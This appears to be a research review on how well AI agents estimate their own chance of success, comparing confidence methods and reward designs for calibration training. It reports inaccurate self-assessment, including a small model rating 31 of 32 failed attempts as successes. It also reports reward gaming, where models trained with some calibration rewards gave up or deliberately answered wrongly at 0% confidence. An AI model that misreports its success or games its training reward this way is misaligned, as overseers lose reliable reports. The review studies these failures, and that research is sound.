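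Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more offers and accepted only about half by the fifth offer. Its profits rose even though it got no better at telling easier tasks from harder ones. It could already do that, but had been accepting too many of the hard ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting most offers and earned roughly nothing. After nine offers, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, despite being told that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

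The models' decisions mostly made sense given their estimates, which suggests that the estimates were the main problem. But the experiment is weaker evidence of whether models know their own abilities. For most models, it used only tasks that every tested model had solved or that every tested model had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognizing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

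### An estimate after every tool call

The third experiment used 499 multi-step tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set that human reviewers had screened for quality. Five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent working on the task estimated its chance of eventual success after each call and again after submitting its patch. According to the prompt, the test measured the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the agent solved the tasks.

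All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked on a task, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. Only four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off) ranked the tasks significantly better in their final estimates than in their estimates after the first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

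The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks by likelihood of success improved early in the work and then got worse. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped separate these from the rest. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which narrowed the gap. A change in the mix of tasks can't explain this, because the researchers carried forward the last estimate of any agent that finished early.

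The Sonnet models' confidence rose, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's fell. In one study, the agent judged its own work as it went along, while in the other, a separate agent read the record. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found that agents overestimated their success, suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already chosen. That tendency could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts.

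### Tests that reject good patches

The pass rates in these studies depend on the hidden tests, which can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct patches because they required details that the task never mentioned, and others were too weak to catch incomplete patches.

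These errors probably don't account for all the overconfidence. Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks in the February study had faulty tests that wrongly failed every patch. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. These are still below the average estimates after the work, although Claude's gap would shrink from 34 points to 4. The real correction should be smaller, because not every broken task rejects good patches. Faulty tests can also make the ranking look worse, since a reviewer that correctly approves a good patch gets no credit if the tests reject it.

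SWE-bench Verified has similar problems. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to find tests that required details the task didn't state, and flagged 23% of the tasks. When they loosened these tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Counting those patches as correct would raise the scores of the top 30 leaderboard entries by about 7 to 12 points. Some of this gain may come from tests that became too lenient, since forced loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged also let 29% of failed patches pass.

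### Newer models

The gaps measured in 2025 and early 2026 no longer apply to current models, because they solve so many of these tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. The 11 systems tested solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the remaining 642. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, so its average confidence could exceed its success rate by at most 0.6 points. An agent that still predicted success 75% of the time would now be underconfident.

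Models can overestimate their chance of success by more on harder tasks, because they succeed less often. In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary asked models to predict their success on tasks that require typing commands into a computer terminal. They tested GLM-5.2, a large open model, and two small ones with 9 billion parameters each. For each task, a model saw only the description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged. They compared the average with the model's success rate over as many as 32 attempts, which measures its chance of success better than a single run does. The tasks came from two sets, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

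| Model | Success on TBLite (%) | Signed gap (points) | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | +13 | 62.3 | +15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | +22 | 31.5 | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | +38 | 21.6 | +41 |

All three models were overconfident, the small ones more so, but they did adjust to difficulty. Success fell by 10 to 24 points between the two sets, while the gap between confidence and success grew by only 2 or 3, so average confidence must have fallen almost as much as success. The estimates were less useful within TBLite. Even GLM-5.2's Brier score of 0.21 was slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by stating its average success rate for every task.

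The small models were also poor at judging finished work. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of success beforehand and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 as successes. This is a single example, but it resembles the qutebrowser case, where the estimate before the work was also more cautious than the review.

Newer models can also underestimate their work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs without access to the source code and then guess their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently guessed too high. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low. For example, it guessed 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

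These guesses are predicted scores, not probabilities of success, so they don't measure calibration in the usual sense. Opus 5's average score was 96.8%, which left little room for it to guess too high. But on a rebuild of the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70% and scored only 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

### What a test of tools would need

None of these studies shows how tools affect an agent's confidence in its success, because none compares estimates for the same tasks with and without tools. Barkan and colleagues tested models without tools on short Python tasks and with tools on much longer ones. Kaddour and colleagues let every estimating agent read the repository. The reviewers couldn't run the patched code to check whether it worked, so their estimates may be a poor guide to how well an agent can judge a patch it is free to test.

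A direct test would give agents the same finished patches under three conditions: reading only the patch, reading the whole repository, and running the code. Because the pass rate would stay the same, any change in calibration would come from the agents' estimates. A second test could have the agent do the task itself with and without a tool, but its success rate would then change too.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a similar design to ask agents how long a programming task would take. The agents saw the task alone, the task with its documentation, or the task with its documentation and a sandbox where they could use tools. The extra information did not consistently make the predictions more accurate, and it lengthened GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates, which were already too long.

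## Confidence estimates compared over whole agent runs

The coding agents in the previous section were asked to estimate their chances of success. A system can also estimate confidence from the token probabilities in a run, or from how well several runs of the same task agree. Researchers who record complete runs can calculate all these estimates on the same data and score them against the same outcomes, so differences in pass rate can't explain why one estimate looks better than another.

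### Three kinds of estimate

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared all three approaches on multi-turn tasks. They used 200 tasks from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of calls to software functions, and 278 from tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a phone company. The five models were gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Each model attempted each task once at temperature 0, a setting that removes most randomness. The paper tested how well the estimates predicted whether that run succeeded.

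Turning token probabilities into a confidence estimate for a whole run takes two steps. The first gives each turn a score, such as the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the agent's action, or their geometric mean, which doesn't penalize long actions. The second combines the turn scores into one. If three turns score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the run's score could be the mean (0.7), the lowest (0.4), the first (0.9) or the last (0.8).

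To measure agreement, Bouchard and Chauhan ran each task three more times at a higher temperature and compared the repeats with the original. One measure divides the number of kinds of action that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If one run uses tools A, B and C and another uses A, B and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Another measure checks whether the agents' closing messages contradict each other. A third is the share of repeats that reached the same outcome as the original, as judged by a small Gemini model given both runs.

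The model judges its own run by reading the record up to its last action and rating its success. The rating is either P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True", or a written yes-or-no verdict with a probability. The model doesn't see the criteria for success.

### How well they rank successful runs

For each approach, Bouchard and Chauhan take the AUROC of the best version on every combination of model and task set, then average these values. The averages are 0.63 for token probabilities, 0.69 for the model's own judgement, 0.71 for agreement between actions, 0.60 for agreement between closing messages and 0.69 for judged agreement. Choosing the best version after seeing the results favors approaches with many versions. Token probabilities had about a dozen, the model's own judgement had two and judged agreement had one.

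Using one fixed method throughout makes the comparison fairer. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and tau2-bench task set. It also includes a simple baseline based on the assumption that shorter runs are more likely to succeed.

| Estimate | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best fixed rule for token probabilities | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.59 |
| Number of turns, fewer being better | 0.66 |
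| Judged agreement with three repeats | 0.68 |

On average, counting turns ranked the runs better than asking the model through P(True), and almost as well as running every task four times. The margin of error for a single combination is typically about ±0.10, so the small differences may not be real. P(True) did much better on BFCL-v4, averaging 0.79.

No rule for combining token probabilities worked in every setting. With gpt-4o-mini, the lowest geometric mean in the run had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks but 0.24 on the phone-company tasks, where failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones. A developer would need to test each rule on the intended model and task before relying on it.

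Agreement has a different weakness, which is that a model can fail in the same way every time. On tau2-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 22% of pairs in which one succeeded, and 40% of pairs in which both failed. When success is rare, both runs fail in most pairs. On the phone-company tasks, gpt-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34.

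Oh and colleagues also ran a smaller pilot on two of the same task sets with larger models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and averaged each estimate over the turns of a run. Stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69, and the token-based measures had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66. Kimi-K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of the phone-company tasks, so its results there depend on only a few failures.

### How well calibrated they are

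The next table averages ECE over all 20 combinations of model and task set in Bouchard and Chauhan's study.

| Estimate | Average ECE | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Judged agreement | 0.23 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Product of token probabilities, mean over turns | 0.25 | 0.06–0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.10–0.56 |
| Stated confidence | 0.32 | 0.05–0.56 |
| Shared kinds of action | 0.32 | 0.09–0.59 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 0.42 | 0.11–0.73 |
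| Geometric mean of token probabilities, mean over turns | 0.51 | 0.15–0.89 |

Only P(True) and stated confidence are meant to be probabilities of success. The others are raw scores, so a low ECE for them may be partly luck. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is usually close to 1 because most tokens are easy to predict, so its ECE rises with the failure rate. Its ECE was 0.89 for gpt-oss-20b on BFCL-v4, where the model failed 95% of the tasks. The product of the token probabilities is lower for long actions, which happened to suit tasks with low success rates.

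The stated confidences were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 80% of the phone-company tasks, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.20 of its ECE of 0.48, and at least 0.28 must come from underconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on only 16% of the shop tasks, so at least 0.40 of its ECE of 0.56 must come from overconfidence.

The coding agents in the previous section were mostly overconfident, and the wording of the prompt may explain part of the difference. Bouchard and Chauhan warn the model in their prompt that partial completion, wrong arguments and skipped confirmations all count as failure, which could make it doubt a run that went well. The record also stops before any final confirmation from the customer.

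### Confidence at each step

These estimates all apply to a finished run. Lin and colleagues instead asked an agent at every step how likely its final answer was to be correct. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions by searching a small set of articles. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly.

Pooled over all steps, the calibration error (the TC-ECE described earlier) was 0.125. This moderate figure hides a large shift from underconfidence to overconfidence.

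| Step | Runs still going | Mean stated chance of success (%) | Runs that succeeded (%) | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49 | 66 | −17 |
| 2 | 299 | 63 | 66 | −2 |
| 3 | 256 | 84 | 68 | +16 |
| 4 | 55 | 62 | 35 | +28 |
| 5 | 29 | 56 | 28 | +28 |
| 6 | 15 | 45 | 13 | +32 |

The shift has two causes. Between the first and third steps, nearly the same set of runs was still going and their success rate hardly changed, so the gap moved because the agent became more confident. After the third step, 201 runs finished, and 77% were right. Most of the runs that continued failed. Stated confidence fell from 84% to 45% by the sixth step, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell further.

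The agent was therefore less confident at step six than at step one, even though it was far more overconfident. Comparing only the first and last rows could wrongly suggest that its confidence grew throughout the run. The late overconfidence is still an error, since a well-calibrated agent would treat an unusually long search as a sign of likely failure. But only two of the 15 runs at step six succeeded, so the size of the gap between confidence and success rate there is very uncertain.

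Recalibrating on the pooled data with isotonic regression reduced the pooled error to 0.028, but the calibration gap was still 26 points at step four and 41 points at step six. The correction mostly fitted the first three steps, which supply 90% of the estimates.

The largest error at any step was also not a reliable sign of the shift. It was 2.3 times the pooled error, but simulations of a perfectly calibrated agent with the same numbers of runs typically gave a ratio of 2.2.

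### A baseline that uses only the step number

Lin and colleagues compared the agent's stated confidence with a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. The regression had a calibration error of 0.046, compared with 0.125 for the agent, although the margin of error for the difference just included zero. The agent's estimates were slightly better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.56, but this difference was also uncertain.

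The baseline had an advantage because it was trained on the outcomes of other runs and the agent was not. After recalibration with the same kind of data, the agent's estimates had a calibration error similar to the baseline's, so they did not clearly improve on a rule that ignores what the agent found.

A fair baseline for a live monitor can use the current step but not the final length of the run, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65. The turn counts in Bouchard and Chauhan's study use the final length. That is reasonable for judging finished runs, but it doesn't show that counting turns would give an early warning.

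### A newer model and longer runs

When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test in August 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose to 71.7% but the pooled calibration error doubled to 0.248. The newer model was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early in a run and 61 points late. The late figure is based on only 13 estimates, because the model's runs averaged 2.7 steps. However, its stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step number, which did no better than chance on such short runs.

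They also tested two smaller models in ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent does household tasks, in runs of up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 32% of 416. The table compares the models' stated chance of success with the baseline, which again uses only the step number.

| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap, steps 1–10 (points) | −12 | +30 |
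| Signed gap, steps 41–50 (points) | +42 | +83 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.650 |
| Calibration error, step number | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC, step number | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Models were overconfident late in the run in all four experiments, while the error at the start depended on the model. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones tend to use up the 50 steps, so which runs are still going affects late overconfidence even more here. This doesn't fully explain the overconfidence, since Llama's average estimate also rose, from around 60% early on to at least 83% in the last ten steps.

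The AUROCs exaggerate how useful the step number would be, because they pool estimates from different steps. Suppose that an agent always states 50% at step 1 and 90% at step 40, and that only failing runs reach step 40. The highest confidences then all belong to failures, so the pooled AUROC is below 0.5, even though the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish between runs at either step. An estimate that falls as the step number rises would have a pooled AUROC above 0.5 for the same reason, but at any one step it is the same for every run, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5.

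Llama's AUROC of 0.29 therefore doesn't prove that it was more confident in failing runs than in successful ones at the same stage. Comparing runs at each step would show whether it was. The pooled AUROC does show that applying a single confidence threshold throughout a run would mislead a monitor.

### Confidence in steps and in the outcome

The agents in ALFWorld also stated their confidence in each action. A planner built into the simulation calculates how many actions remain, so Lin and colleagues could label an action as correct if it did not increase that number. By this standard, both models were underconfident. In the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its actions was about 31 points too low, while its confidence in the whole task was 42 points too high. Good calibration on individual actions therefore doesn't imply good calibration on the whole task, or vice versa.

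In runs with at least one mistake, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the mistaken action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues blame the steps spent on recovery. Harder tasks may also cause both early mistakes and eventual failure.

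Because the steps were correlated, multiplying their success rates underestimated how often runs had no mistakes, as expected. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the rates for the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no mistakes in those steps, but 62% of runs had none.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered chains of four unrelated questions, and overconfidence had a much larger effect than correlation. For mathematics questions answered in one conversation, the product of the four stated confidences averaged 84%, but the model got all four right 42% of the time. Overconfidence on the individual questions made the product 47 points too high, and correlation offset 5 of those points.

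### A model fitted to features of the run

Instead of choosing one signal, a developer can let past runs determine how to combine many. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, proposed a method of this kind called Holistic Trajectory Calibration. It works on a finished run in three stages:

1. It records the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote at each step.
2. It reduces them, with the number and length of the steps, to 48 features.
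3. A logistic regression, fitted on past runs with known outcomes, converts the features into a probability of success.

Some features describe how token confidence changes from step to step, and others describe how much it varies within a step. Another group covers the first and last steps, because an uncertain ending may be a warning. The last five features measure only the number of steps and how much text they contain. One version of the method uses all 48 features, while a reduced version drops those that add little.

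Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, mainly using GPT-4.1 to run an agent that writes code and can search the web. Most benchmarks had 500 runs, and the researchers tested the regression on runs not used to fit it. The table gives results for the reduced version.

| Benchmark | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.64 |
| MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.82 |
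| StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.75 |
| SimpleQA | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.73 |
| GPQA | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.71 |
| GAIA | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.69 |

The agent's stated confidence was much worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.121 on SimpleQA, 0.454 on GPQA and 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam. But much of the improvement over stated confidence could come from learning how often the agent succeeds. The improved estimates' Brier score of 0.090 on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that only about 10% of the runs succeeded. Always stating 10% confidence would then give an ECE near 0 and almost the same Brier score.

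Temperature scaling is also too weak a baseline on that exam, because it can't move a confidence of 90% below 50%. If an agent's scores are nearly all above 50% and the agent is right 10% of the time, the lowest ECE that temperature scaling can reach is around 0.4, close to the 0.436 that Zhang and colleagues report for token probabilities from the last step. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit and would have been a stronger baseline.

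Ranking is a better test of whether the 48 features add information, because recalibration can't improve it much. The reduced version beat the best simple token measure by about 0.05 in AUROC on SimpleQA and 0.06 on GPQA, but by less than 0.02 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains are real on some tasks but much smaller than one would infer from the changes in ECE.

### Using the fitted model on new tasks

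A regression fitted on one benchmark sometimes worked well on a similar one. The regression fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly lower than the 0.082 from fitting on HotpotQA itself. On GPQA, its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a regression fitted on GPQA.

Calibration failed most clearly in the move from MMLU-Pro to Humanity's Last Exam. ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504, but AUROC stayed at about 0.64. The features ranked the runs just as well, but the probabilities still reflected MMLU-Pro, where the agent usually succeeded. A developer could correct much of the calibration error with a small number of outcomes from the new task.

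Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general assistants. It had a better ECE than a version fitted on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.65 against 0.69). Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from stating 50% confidence every time. These results are weak support for describing it as a universal tool.

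Length alone was again surprisingly informative. On runs combined from seven benchmarks, the five features for steps and text reached an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.84 for all 48 features. Combining the benchmarks probably raised both figures, because features that identify a run's benchmark also help predict whether the run succeeded. This would explain why 0.84 is higher than the result for any single benchmark.

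### What each method needs

The choice between these estimates often depends on what a developer has access to.

| Estimate | Extra computation | Token probabilities | Labelled past runs | Usable during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities combined across turns | Almost none | Yes | To choose the rule | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A line per step, or one review | No | Only to recalibrate | Yes |
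| P(True) | One review | Yes | Only to recalibrate | Yes |
| Agreement among runs | Three more runs in this study | No | Only to recalibrate | No |
| Step number | Almost none | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Almost none | Yes | Yes, hundreds in this study | Not as tested |

Measuring agreement between runs is the most expensive option, because three repeats roughly quadruple the cost of a task. The judge that compares the runs adds only about $0.002. On tau2-bench, the average AUROC was 0.63 with one repeat and 0.68 with three, so a developer could save money by accepting a somewhat weaker signal. Repeats may also be impossible if the agent's actions can't be undone.

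On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that 25 labelled runs were enough to improve on the calibration of the raw stated confidence in about three-quarters of their trials, and 200 were enough in almost all. More labels didn't improve the ranking by either stated confidence or the step number.

Token probabilities are harder to get. Oh and colleagues note that most leading models don't consistently provide them. Even when they are available, they may not cover the tokens in a tool call. For this reason, Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write each action as ordinary text, though most deployed agents don't call tools this way.

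## Experiments that train models to state calibrated confidence

Recalibration and the fitted models in the previous section convert a model's signals into better probabilities, whereas training can change the confidence that the model itself states. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, a program scores every response, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The scoring rule, called the reward, therefore determines whether training favors accurately stated confidence.

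### Rewarding only correct answers

The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer gets the same reward whether the model states 60% or 100% confidence in it, so training favors neither. A guess also never scores worse than "I don't know", as in ordinary benchmark grading.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. Answering a question required information from two paragraphs, but the eight provided included both, one or neither of them, so some questions required guessing.

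Training the model to answer correctly raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with this accuracy would get the same scores if it always stated 100% confidence.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA because accuracy rose so much, but it rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed. The paper concludes that this training harms calibration. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100% on both HotpotQA and the other sets. The experiment doesn't show why confidence rose, since the reward doesn't favor high confidence and the researchers asked this model for its confidence only when testing it.

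### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the reward depends on both the answer's correctness and the model's stated confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that value, as in the Brier score. A correct answer therefore receives 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one receives −q².

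| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, which gives p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

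The reward for correctness is essential, because a model trained on the Brier score alone can get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their question sets.

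### Results inside and outside the training tasks

The arrows in the table go from the results of the model trained only for correct answers to those of the model trained with RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained one pair of models on HotpotQA and another on mathematics problems, and also tested each pair on other kinds of questions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
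| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5 → 50.9 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to other questions, where ECE was still above 0.20. The proof concerns the best response to each question the reward is applied to, so it guarantees nothing about questions unlike those in training. After training on HotpotQA, the model ranked its answers about as well on the other sets as on HotpotQA itself, though its confidence levels were much less accurate there.

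A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. Its AUROC was only 0.58 on the six other datasets. On mathematics, this classifier ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the model was first trained on 500 examples of how to analyze uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

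RLCR also makes the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the gain came from the reward rather than the analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

Some inconsistency remained. When a question has one right answer, a model's confidences in the different answers it gives on repeated attempts should add up to no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets.

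### Giving up at zero confidence

Xuan and colleagues found a weakness in the same reward when they used it to train search agents. A correct answer at 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong answer at 0% (first row of the reward table). A model that has started to state 0% therefore gains nothing by finding the right answer unless it also raises its confidence.

A 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% accuracy on Natural Questions after training for correct answers and 22.3% after training with RLCR. The RLCR model's calibration scores looked excellent, with ECE down from 0.528 to 0.091 and AUROC up from 0.600 to 0.941.

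These scores suggest that the model stated only 0% or 100% confidence. Its Brier score was also 0.091, and the two measures are equal when a model uses only those two values. Suppose the model gave 100% confidence to every correct answer and to wrong answers on 9.1% of the questions. It would then have stated 100% confidence on about 31% of questions and been right on 71% of those. On the other 69%, it would have given a wrong answer, or none, at 0% confidence. The AUROC would be 0.941, exactly the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces the model's AUROC on HotpotQA. The model apparently answered some questions with full confidence and gave up on the rest, including many that it could have answered.

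Giving up is never the best strategy under this reward, because an attempt with a chance of success p, stated accurately, earns p² on average. But the incentive to try is very weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 when only correctness counts. An overconfident model is also penalized heavily at first. If it has a 20% chance of being right but states 90% confidence, its expected reward is −0.45, which it can raise to 0 by stating 0%. This could explain how the model got stuck, although the experiment didn't test it.

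The strength of the incentive depends on the weight λ given to the squared error. If the model states its true probability, its expected reward is:

p − λ × p(1 − p) = (1 − λ) × p + λ × p²

With λ = 1, this is the p² of RLCR. With λ = 2, it is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues observed this behavior in Qwen2.5-3B. On the hardest part of a HotpotQA variant, accuracy was 21.0% with a correctness-only reward and 9.6% with λ = 2. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

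With λ = 1, the same 3-billion-parameter model lost no more than about 2 points of accuracy in any of the reported tests, so RLCR doesn't always make a small model give up. The search agents had a different task and training method, and either difference could have affected the result.

Another result supports the idea that a weak incentive can be harmful even when reporting the true probability of being correct maximizes the expected reward. Tan and colleagues tested a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. The best report is again the true probability, p, but the expected reward is about p²/2 when p is small, so the incentive on hard questions is even weaker. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the easiest questions fell from 53% to 33%.

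### A reward with a guaranteed margin

Xuan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to reduce λ to 1/3, so that a correct answer at 0% confidence earns 2/3 and a wrong one earns 0. The other was a new reward with two positive weights, β₁ and β₂:

- Correct answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − q)²]
- Wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. This guarantees a margin of 1 between them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model should state its true probability. The expected reward is:

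p + p × β₁ × (2q − q²) − (1 − p) × β₂ × q²

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives the confidence that earns the most:

q = pβ₁ / [pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂]

For any p between 0 and 1, this equals p only if β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 67%. If β₂ is twice β₁, it does best by stating 33%. Tan and colleagues prove a general condition that leads to the same result. If f(q) is the reward for a correct answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, an accurate report can be optimal at every probability only if:

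q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0

Here the left-hand side is 2q(1 − q)(β₁ − β₂), which is zero for all q only when the weights are equal.

The January 2026 version of the paper says that both weights are above zero but doesn't give the values used. Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether the reward favored true probabilities or deliberately shifted ones.

When the two weights are equal, the new reward is the weighted version with λ = β/(1 + β), multiplied by 1 + β. If both weights were 1/2, for example, it would be the λ = 1/3 reward multiplied by 1.5. The same responses score best under both rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

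Rewards can produce different errors even when stating the true probability is the best strategy under all of them. Tan and colleagues compared several such rewards that differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Models were generally more overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence less.

### Results with search and with code

The table gives accuracy and ECE on Natural Questions for the three models that Xuan and colleagues trained to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

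| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1%, 0.528 | 45.7%, 0.452 | 61.1%, 0.363 |
| RLCR (λ = 1) | 22.3%, 0.091 | 28.5%, 0.115 | 65.2%, 0.221 |
| Weighted (λ = 1/3) | 44.5%, 0.307 | 44.2%, 0.274 | 67.7%, 0.281 |
| Guaranteed margin | 45.5%, 0.303 | 45.5%, 0.272 | 69.3%, 0.238 |

Both remedies prevented the large losses of accuracy, but they also eliminated much of the improvement in ECE. Their results are similar, as expected if the two rewards are nearly equivalent. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on Natural Questions even with RLCR. But on SimpleQA-verified, a harder set that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 24.4% with RLCR, compared with 40.7% after training for correct answers and 40.9% with the margin reward.

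AUROC also improved with the margin reward, from 0.600 to 0.699 for the smallest model, so the training did more than lower every stated confidence. Temperature scaling, tested for comparison, reduced ECE only slightly. But the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to past answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well ordinary recalibration would have worked.

The models stayed better calibrated than the correctness-only models when the researchers replaced the Wikipedia copy with live web search, and their accuracy stayed within a point of those models' accuracy. The test is useful because the search results were new to the models, although the questions were still short and factual.

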